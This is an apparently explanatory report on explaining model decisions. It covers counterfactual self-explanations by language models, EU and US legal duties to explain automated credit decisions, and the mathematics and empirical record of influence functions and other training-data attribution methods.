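Success also depends on the task. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models on six datasets and found that most edits worked, but that most models succeeded less than 10% of the time on school maths problems. In one case, they asked Llama-3.1-70B to revise a problem so that the answer would become 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

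In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models were much better at editing the text so that their own answer changed. The smallest models succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases and the largest in 87% to 94%, depending on the task and the model family. The high figures are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they appear. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" in a film review would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model can succeed without using any information specific to itself. The income and house-price tests are harder because the model must identify its own threshold.

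When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models first name the words responsible for an answer, the edits became smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as important. The edits did not change the answers more reliably.

Ordinary written explanations contain some information about what would change an answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 18 other models would answer slightly altered questions, with and without seeing those models' explanations of their original answers. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five models to make the wrong prediction.

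Testing an edit is safer than trusting the model's account of it. Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. They also trained models to predict how such edits would affect the models' own behavior. Training improved these predictions even on kinds of prompt absent from the training, though the researchers note that anyone who wants to know the effect of one edit can just run it.

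### What the law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice took a different view in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

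An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how (summarised in *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it would not be concise or intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court did not make it compulsory.

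A company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It should therefore matter most when an employee makes the final decision with a model's help, since the GDPR's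 rules on explanation mainly cover fully automated decisions.

It is uncertain when people can start to rely on Article 86. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules that classify these systems as high-risk among those postponed, and they apply only from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, and an applicant could reply that lawmakers left Article 86 in force.

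American law requires less detail but covers credit refusals whether or not a model made them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low is not sufficient. Its official commentary lets lenders choose the reasons by comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the loan example, it could be enough for the lender to cite "level of debt" without saying what would happen if the applicant paid it off.

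### Whether these methods can meet the duties

Feature attribution can supply the kind of reasons American law requires if the lender avoids baselines such as the applicant with neither feature, because debt gets a Shapley value of zero against that baseline. The lender's choice between the commentary's two comparison groups can also change the reasons given for the same refusal.

Counterfactuals fit the Court's remark about different data, and they have an advantage over surrogates. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, not the model. This objection is weaker against a counterfactual, because the lender can run the changed application through the actual model and confirm the result. If the lender's records wrongly list the applicant's debt as high, the counterfactual also shows that the error determined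 the outcome.

But a correct counterfactual describes only one alternative. It does not set out the "procedure and principles" that the Court requires, and it may leave out the data that a person would most want to challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates recourse, which concerns a future decision, from contestability, which concerns the one already made. A loan applicant who learns that low debt would have led to approval knows what to do next, but still doesn't know whether the lender was right to give debt so much weight.

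Bordt, Finck and colleagues objected more broadly in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for meeting the law's transparency aims when the parties have opposing interests, as a lender and a refused applicant do. The lender chooses the method, the baseline and the distance. Since many different explanations can be defended for the same decision, the lender can pick one that makes the decision look reasonable. Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on mathematical grounds, arguing that local explanations are too limited to analyse arbitrarily complex models reliably.

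The objection is strongest when the applicant must take the lender's word. A regulator could leave the lender less room to choose by fixing the distance and the list of changeable features in advance. If it could run the model, it could also look for counterfactuals the lender had left out. The 2025 ruling helps somewhat, because it lets regulators and courts see information that a company withholds from the applicant. But they get this information to decide what the applicant may see, and the ruling does not require them to test the explanation against the model.

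## How do influence functions trace a prediction to training examples?

Training-data attribution examines how different training data would have changed the model's prediction for the same application, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the application and keeps the model fixed. For example, attribution can estimate what the applicant's score would have been if the lender's records had left out one past borrower.

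The direct way to measure how a training example affected a prediction is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and comparing the outputs. But every example needs its own retraining. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) took only 17 seconds to train a small image classifier on half of a standard set of 50,000 photographs. Even at that speed, leaving out each photograph in turn would take about ten days. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) write that training a large language model even once costs millions of dollars. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

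### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ. Training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Instead of deleting z all at once, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reduce its weight by an amount ε and follow the parameters θ(ε) that minimize

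R(θ) − ε · L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original training problem. At ε = 1/n the loss on z cancels out, which leaves the problem of training without z. At any minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ(ε)) − ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

As ε grows, the parameters have to move to keep this equation true. The implicit function theorem guarantees that they move smoothly if the loss curves upwards in every direction around θ*, so we can differentiate the equation with respect to ε. At ε = 0 this gives

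H · dθ/dε = ∇L(z, θ*)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of H gives the rate at which the parameters move. If they keep moving at that rate until ε = 1/n, then

change in parameters on removing z ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last step is to see what this does to the output f that we want to explain, such as one applicant's score. By the chain rule,

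change in f on removing z ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The influence of a training example z is the change in the output caused by including z, which is the negative of the change caused by removing it. Removing an example with positive influence would therefore lower the output. Published formulas differ in sign. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) differentiates with respect to added weight, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign for removal. The measured output is often a loss, and an example that raises the loss makes the prediction worse.

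The gradient of z's loss measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. It is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have the most influence. The inverse Hessian accounts for how tightly the other examples constrain the parameters. If they constrain a parameter tightly, the loss curves steeply in that direction and removing z barely changes the parameter. The gradient of f measures how much each parameter change affects this prediction.

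Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian is needed, using a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Many of the training images that made the model worse at recognising a particular 7 were other 7s, which the model treated as very different from that one. When the Hessian was left out, every 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt.

### Three numbers and a loan

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, which is its prediction for every case, and trains on the values 2, 4 and 9 with the squared loss (θ − y)². The best prediction is their mean, 5. To estimate the effect of removing the 9, we need three quantities:

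- The gradient of the loss on the 9 is 2(5 − 9) = −8.
- The Hessian is 2, the second derivative of the squared loss.
- The output is θ itself, so its gradient is 1.

The estimated change is (1/3) · (1/2) · (−8) = −1.33. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature with all three examples present. Removing the 9 lowers the curvature from 2 to 4/3, and using 4/3 in the formula gives the exact change, −2. For a mean of n values, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate. That factor is 1.5 for three values but only about 1.01 for 100.

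The influences of 2, 4 and 9 are −1, −0.33 and +1.33. They add up to zero because the gradients of all the examples cancel at the minimum, so unlike Shapley values, they do not divide a prediction into shares.

The same arithmetic applies to the loan model, where each score is the share of past borrowers of that kind who repaid. Suppose the records contain 100 borrowers of each kind. The refused applicant, with steady income and high debt, has a score of 0.5. Each of the 50 borrowers of that kind who repaid has an influence of +0.005 on this score, and each of the 50 who did not has an influence of −0.005. The other 300 borrowers have no influence, because the formula has enough parameters to fit each kind separately.

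That would change if the lender used a formula without the interaction term. Fitted to the same records, that formula would give this applicant a score of 0.575, and borrowers of every kind would affect it. A borrower with low debt and no steady income who repaid would lower the score, because that repayment leads the formula to give more weight to low debt and less to income. The influential examples depend on the model as well as the data.

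### What Koh and Liang found

Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining for a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For one test image that the model got wrong, they removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely. Because they removed only images with large estimates, this test could not reveal images whose influence the formula had greatly underestimated.

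The derivation assumes that the loss has a second derivative, which is not always true. Support vector machines, a kind of classifier, use a loss with a sharp corner, and the influence estimates for one such model were far too large. Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a smooth curve when computing influence, without retraining the model, and the correlation between the estimates and the results of actual retraining rose to 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 for a small neural network that had not finished training, but later tests on neural networks were less favourable.

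Influence functions can also help find wrong labels. In one experiment, researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the emails used to train a spam filter, then ranked the emails by self-influence, the effect of each email on the model's loss for that same email. A mislabelled email usually scores highly because little else in the data supports its label. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking them at random or starting with those with the highest loss.

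Another experiment compared two classifiers trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. One was a support vector machine. The other was Inception, a large image network, and Koh and Liang retrained only its last layer. Both correctly classified a photograph of a clownfish as a fish. For the support vector machine, the influential training photographs were those with pixels similar to the clownfish photograph's, and among these the fish helped the correct prediction while the dogs hurt it. For the network, influence depended much less on pixel similarity. The most helpful photographs shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, though some photographs of dogs were also among the most helpful.

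A related formula estimates the effect of altering a training example instead of removing it. Koh and Liang used it to attack the network. For each of the 591 test photographs that the network had classified correctly, they altered one training photograph too slightly to see and then retrained the last layer. This reversed the prediction for 57% of the test photographs. Altering ten training photographs for each test photograph reversed all but one of the predictions.

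### Handling the Hessian in large models

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, which is a trillion entries for a million parameters. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. But the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and one vector. A program can compute this product, H⁻¹∇f, once for each prediction and then take its dot product with the gradient of every training example.

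Iterative solvers find this product without ever writing out the Hessian, because multiplying the Hessian by a vector costs about as much as computing a gradient. One solver, conjugate gradients, turns the problem into a search for the minimum of a quadratic function. Another, LiSSA, starts with the vector v and repeats

r ← v + (I − H) r

where I is the identity matrix. For a single number with H = 0.5 and v = 1, this produces 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer, 1/0.5 = 2. LiSSA can use a few random training examples at each step instead of all of them. But it is slow where the loss is nearly flat. With H = 0.01, it takes about 460 steps to get within 1% of the answer, and large networks often need thousands.

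Neural networks also violate the assumption that the loss curves upwards in every direction. It may be flat in some directions, where the curvature has no inverse, or curve downwards in others because training stopped early. Damping adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction. If the curvature is 0.001, a λ of 0.01 reduces its inverse from 1,000 to about 91. Bae and colleagues point out that this amounts to penalising any movement away from the trained parameters, so damping also changes what the formula estimates.

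Researchers also often replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were a linear function of the parameters. This keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss. For the usual losses, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters using a further approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the matrix would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part with two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which take little compute to invert. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then corrects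 the approximation by estimating the curvature separately along each of the million directions that the two matrices define.

In tests on small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and far faster when there were many predictions to explain. Both were more accurate than a version that left out the curvature. Accuracy was measured against a restricted form of retraining that keeps the model close to its trained state, not against retraining from scratch. Sindlinger and colleagues later used the approximation without the final correction, because they had found that the correction did not clearly improve the results.

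Even when the inverse is quick to compute, influence functions still require a gradient for every training example. For a language model, searching the whole training set would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients to fit in memory, so that they could compare each training gradient with many queries at once. They also tried searching only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses influential texts that express a similar idea in different words.

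Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by the same random matrix, which turns millions of numbers into perhaps a few thousand. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that, with high probability, dot products between the shortened gradients stay close to those between the original gradients.

### Other ways to credit training examples

Several other methods avoid the Hessian or use it differently. They also measure different things, as an example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9 can show.

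| Method | 2 | 4 | 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −1 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out retraining | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| TracIn, one pass of training | 0.4 | 0.72 | 1.58 | 2.70, the change in prediction |
| Representer points, penalty of 0.25 | −2.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 4, the prediction |

**TracIn** (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*) credits each example with the change that occurred each time training used it. In the table, the prediction starts at 0 and training uses each value once, in order, with a step size of 0.1. The prediction moves to 0.4, then 1.12, then 2.70. The 2 gets a positive score because it raised the prediction from 0, but its influence is negative because the fully trained model's prediction of 5 would be higher without it. The scores add up to the whole change from the untrained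 model, much as integrated gradients add up to the difference between the predictions for an input and its baseline. The untrained model serves as the baseline here.

Garima and colleagues normally measure the loss on a test example z′ instead of the prediction. They approximate each step's reduction in that loss by

η · ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ)

where η is the step size, and add up the results for all the steps that used z. In one test, the approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at each step. As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes, the ideal version assumes that each step uses a single example, which is unrealistic. The practical version therefore computes gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that this may make the estimates less accurate.

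The main argument for TracIn is that it handles duplicates better than leave-one-out retraining. If the training data contains two copies of an example, removing one may change almost nothing, even though the pair had a large effect. Leave-one-out retraining then gives both copies a score near zero, while TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it. In a test on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels, ranking by TracIn's self-influence placed more than 80% of the errors in the first fifth of the list. Influence functions and representer points placed fewer than half there. But finding wrong labels is only indirect evidence that a method correctly explains other predictions.

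**Representer points** split the prediction itself among the training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network whose training includes a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights in the last layer. When the gradient for that layer is zero, its weights are a sum of contributions from the training examples. The network's output for a test case t, before its conversion to a probability, is then

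Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ)

where fᵢ and fₜ are the activations entering the last layer for training example i and for the test case. The weight αᵢ is −1/(2λn) times the gradient of example i's loss with respect to the output. An example therefore contributes a lot if the network represents it much like the test case and its own loss still pulls on the output. In the table, every fᵢ is 1 and the penalty lowers the prediction from 5 to 4. The 4 contributes nothing because the model predicts it exactly.

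Yeh and colleagues used this method to find out why a network had labelled an antelope a deer. The training photographs that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes beside other animals and were labelled as the other animal. The method takes under a minute on a trained image network, but it doesn't account for how examples shaped the earlier layers. It also usually requires refitting the last layer, so Garima and colleagues object that it may explain a slightly different model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) suggests that the method might count as intrinsic rather than post-hoc, because it depends on how the last layer was trained.

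**Datamodels** apply the idea behind LIME to the training set. Ilyas and colleagues trained many models on random subsets of the data and recorded each model's output for a single test case. They then used Lasso to fit a linear surrogate that predicts this output based on which training examples the subset included. ContextCite does the same with the sentences of a document, but each of its samples requires only one run of an existing model, while each datamodel sample requires training a new one. For the photographs mentioned earlier, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data.

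The surrogates were accurate, with a correlation above 0.99 between their predictions and the average outputs of models trained on new subsets. They also showed that, for half of the test photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training photographs out of 50,000 would make models misclassify them. Because each sample used to fit a datamodel comes from a newly trained model, the datamodel describes what this kind of training tends to produce, not a particular deployed model.

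**TRAK** (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed for similar accuracy with much less computation. It first approximates a trained network as a linear function of its parameters. This turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, which random projection makes short enough to handle. Statisticians had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, which includes the kind of correction that closed the gap in the example of the 9. Park and colleagues dropped that correction because it made little difference with so many examples. TRAK averages the scores over several models trained on random subsets, then sets small scores to zero.

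The TRAK paper tests its scores by training new models on random halves of the data and checking how well the summed scores of the included examples predict the order of the models' outputs. On an image task and a language task, TRAK did about as well as datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster, and much better than influence functions and TracIn. Because TRAK averages over several models, its scores, like those of datamodels, partly describe the training procedure.

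### What examples reveal that features cannot

A feature attribution explains a prediction in terms of the finished model, so it can't show whether the model learned from good evidence. The refused applicant's high debt has a Shapley value of −0.4 relative to an approved applicant, whether or not the lender's records are correct. The influence scores point to the 50 borrowers with steady income and high debt who are recorded as not having repaid. If ten of them had actually repaid, correcting the records would raise the applicant's score from 0.5 to 0.6, and the lender would approve the loan.

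Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing from the training data most of the children who had not returned. This left four children among about 20,000 patients, and three of the four had been readmitted. The model then made many errors on other children. The cause was not obvious from its coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. For one misclassified child, however, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A feature attribution might have shown that age mattered to this prediction, but not that the model had learned about children from four cases.

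Conversely, a list of influential examples does not show which of their features mattered. The 100 most influential borrowers for the refused applicant all have steady income and high debt, but the list does not show that debt led to the refusal. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) likewise contrasts influence functions, which trace a prediction to training texts, with heatmaps over the words of the input. The two approaches can be combined. When Koh and Liang computed how changes to the four children's records would affect the prediction, the feature for being a child accounted for much of the records' influence.

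## Do influence functions predict what retraining would do?

Koh and Liang's estimates matched retraining closely for a logistic regression and fairly well for one small neural network. A lender who wants to predict how correcting a training record would change a refused applicant's score needs estimates that are accurate for its own model, which may be much larger.

### What the derivation assumes

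The influence formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that removing one example moves the parameters so little that a straight-line extrapolation is accurate. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights comes close to meeting all three assumptions when the dataset is large, but neural networks can violate all of them.

A small change to the loan model gives its loss many minima. Suppose the formula has no interaction term and the records contain only two kinds of borrower: 100 with both features, of whom 90% repaid, and 100 with neither, of whom 20% repaid. Any weights for income and low debt that add up to 0.7 fit these records equally well. The two features always occur together, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them keeps its starting value.

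If both weights start at 0, each ends at 0.35, and an applicant with steady income and high debt scores 0.55. If income's weight starts at 0.2 instead, the weights end at 0.45 and 0.25, and the same applicant scores 0.65 and gets the loan. Removing the record of one borrower who had both features and repaid would change this applicant's score by only about 0.0005, about 1/200 as much as changing the starting weight did.

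Large networks also rarely reach a minimum. Developers often stop training early to save computation or to keep the network from fitting quirks of the training data.

### The fragility debate

It was unclear how much these violations matter in practice until *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. The comparisons mostly used rank correlation, which is 1 if the two methods put the training examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

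"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" first tested a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The correlation between the estimated influences and the effects of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. Even in the small network, the estimates were reliable only for the most influential training images, and they matched retraining much less well for images with low influence scores.

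For two photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network a little longer without removing any images, the loss on one of the photographs fell by 0.68, enough to hide the effect of removing one image. Most of the figures for large networks also come from one or two test images and 40 or 50 training images for each, so the general decline in correlation with network size is better supported than any single figure.

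Bae and colleagues replied that much of the disagreement came from comparing the estimates with the wrong quantity. They split the gap between an influence estimate and the result of retraining from scratch into five parts.

| Source of the gap | Retraining without the example | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | starts from the initial parameters | starts from the trained parameters |
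| Proximity | lets the parameters move freely | penalises movement, because of damping |
| Non-convergence | includes the effect of further training | leaves out that effect |
| Linearisation | follows the curves of the loss | extrapolates in a straight line |
| Solver | needs no inverse Hessian | approximates the inverse Hessian's product with a vector |

They measured each of the five parts of the disagreement by how far it moved the model's outputs. All five were small in logistic regression. In neural networks, from simple classifiers to a two-layer language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. Linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Non-convergence contributed most in the language model, which they had stopped training after ten passes through the data.

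### What the estimates do approximate

The three large gaps are differences in what is being estimated, so better arithmetic would not close them. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a target that leaves them out, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a trained network with parameters θₛ, whether or not training had converged, it gives the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(h(xᵢ, θ), h(xᵢ, θₛ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

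Here h(xᵢ, θ) is the network's output for training example i, and λ is the damping constant. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output is from the old one:

D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ℓ′(yₛ)(y − yₛ)

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the output. For squared loss, D is simply (y − yₛ)². The first term of the objective keeps the network's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their trained values. The PBRF thus describes how the existing model would change if it had to unlearn z while otherwise staying much the same.

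The model that trains on 2, 4 and 9 illustrates the difference from retraining. If training stopped early, when the prediction was 4, before reaching the mean of 5, further training without the 9 would lower the prediction to 3, a change of −1. But further training on all three values would raise it to 5. The −1 therefore combines a rise of 1 from the extra training with a fall of 2 from removing the 9.

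The PBRF leaves out the extra training. Without damping, it minimizes (θ − 4)² − (1/3)(θ − 9)², which gives θ = 1.5, a change of −2.5. This is more than the fall of 2 because the loss on the 9 has a steeper gradient at a prediction of 4 than at 5. The influence formula gives a change of −1.67, which is too small by a factor of 1.5, as in the earlier calculation. With more training values, it would approach the PBRF.

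Bae and colleagues tested influence functions on five networks trained on handwritten digits. They removed randomly chosen images and compared the estimated changes in test loss with the actual ones. The estimates had a rank correlation of between −0.08 and 0.12 with the results of retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF.

The PBRF is a reasonable target for someone looking for mislabelled records, who wants to know which examples the current model depends on. It is less useful to a lender who plans to delete some records and train a new model, because all the gaps it leaves out will affect that model.

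Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues proved in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that the influence formula does not need a loss with a single minimum. If training has stopped at a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible, then slightly changing one example's weight creates a new such point nearby, which the formula approximates. But retraining might not end at that point.

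Schioppa and colleagues also found that two training runs that differ only in the weight given to a few examples drift apart exponentially. For BERT, a language model, influence scores predicted the effects of reweighting well for the first few steps of further training. The correlation between predicted and actual effects then quickly fell to around zero, even though the runs used the same batches and random seeds. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of brief fine-tuning but not of full retraining.

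They therefore suggest using influence functions to correct wrong predictions. For each wrong prediction, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported it and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this worked far more often than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. With an image network, the average gain in success rate was only 2%.

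### When the same data give different models

Training usually involves random choices, including the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so one dataset can produce many models, as in the loan example. Influence scores vary between these models. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the positions of two images in the training order. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

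No attribution method can predict this kind of variation from the data alone. Let f be the output of a model retrained on a changed dataset, and f̂ the method's prediction of it. The expected squared error is then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce the first term, but the second comes from the randomness of training and is the same for every method.

One response is to define influence on the whole distribution of outcomes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare the outputs of many models trained with an example and many trained without it. Their method can measure the difference as a change in mean, a change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, one example had the largest effect on the mean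 and another had the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the second example shifted the mean only modestly but made the models disagree much more with each other.

Something similar could happen with the loan records that left income and debt indistinguishable. If they included one borrower with steady income and high debt, that record would determine how the 0.7 was split. Without it, the split would again depend on the starting point.

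Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models so little that detecting the effect takes many training runs. A low correlation with a single retrained model may therefore be weak evidence against an attribution method.

However, a distribution does not always give a single ranking of examples. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will train only once should probably remove the first, but one who will train many models and keep the best gains more by removing the second. Panda and colleagues propose measuring an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish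 runs that included it from runs that did not.

But an applicant receives a decision from one particular model. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore fix every random choice, so the variance term disappears and the output depends only on the training data. They then ask how that model would have turned out if the same run had used different data.

### Differentiating through training

With the randomness fixed, training is a long sequence of calculations. If each example has a weight of 1 when included and 0 when left out, the chain rule gives the rate at which the final output changes with each weight. This approach, called unrolled differentiation, does not require the loss to have a single minimum or training to converge.

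The earlier TracIn example made a single pass through 2, 4 and 9, starting from a prediction of 0. Each update moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards the current value, which also removes a fifth of any difference that earlier values made. The 2 raises the prediction by 0.4, but the next two updates reduce that effect to 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256.

| Value | TracIn score | Unrolled derivative | Change on repeating the run without the value |
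|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.256 | −0.256 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.576 | −0.576 |
| 9 | 1.576 | 1.576 | −1.576 |

TracIn overstates the effects of the earlier values because it adds up the steps as if removing one would not change the others, an error that Schioppa and colleagues also point out. The unrolled derivative is exact here because training uses each value once and the final prediction is linear in each weight. In a neural network, the unrolled derivative is only a linear approximation.

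Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this unrolled derivative approaches the ordinary influence formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The step size must shrink suitably and training must settle at a local minimum, among other conditions, but the loss can have more than one minimum. In their test on a dataset about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the derivative and the formula rose to about 0.9 late in training. These results support the formula as a derivative, but they do not show that the derivative predicts what happens when an example's weight falls to 0.

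Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative exactly for large models. It starts with the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backwards through training one update at a time. At each update, it calculates how much changing the weight of each example in the batch would affect the output, then how sensitive the output was to the parameters before the update. An example's influence is the sum of its effects over all updates. Storing every intermediate state of the network would take too much memory, so MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others.

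MAGIC was tested by removing random 1% subsets of the training data, repeating the training with the same random choices, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.96, while the best earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by at least a factor of ten.

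The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which is better suited to predicting what a new training run would typically produce. The Gemma result covers only fine-tuning, a short final stage of training, and not the earlier training on much more text. Even so, the scores show that a first-order estimate can predict the results of retraining very accurately when it uses the exact derivative and the randomness is fixed.

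MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights of the training examples changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then leaves out any influence the data had during those steps.

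MAGIC's other limitation is that it needs a separate pass back through training for each prediction it explains, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining one CIFAR-10 prediction took 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the computation they need stays roughly constant as the number of predictions grows, while MAGIC's rises in proportion.

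*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by using each backward pass to measure a weighted combination of many predictions. It then estimates the influences on each prediction from a limited number of these combinations. This takes fewer passes but is much less accurate. For 500 CIFAR-10 predictions, the exact method needed 500 passes and reached a correlation of 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed. The paper's best method for this purpose, SPELL, reached 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100. On a language model fine-tuned on children's stories, SPELL reached 0.39 and 0.55, compared with 0.995 for the exact method.

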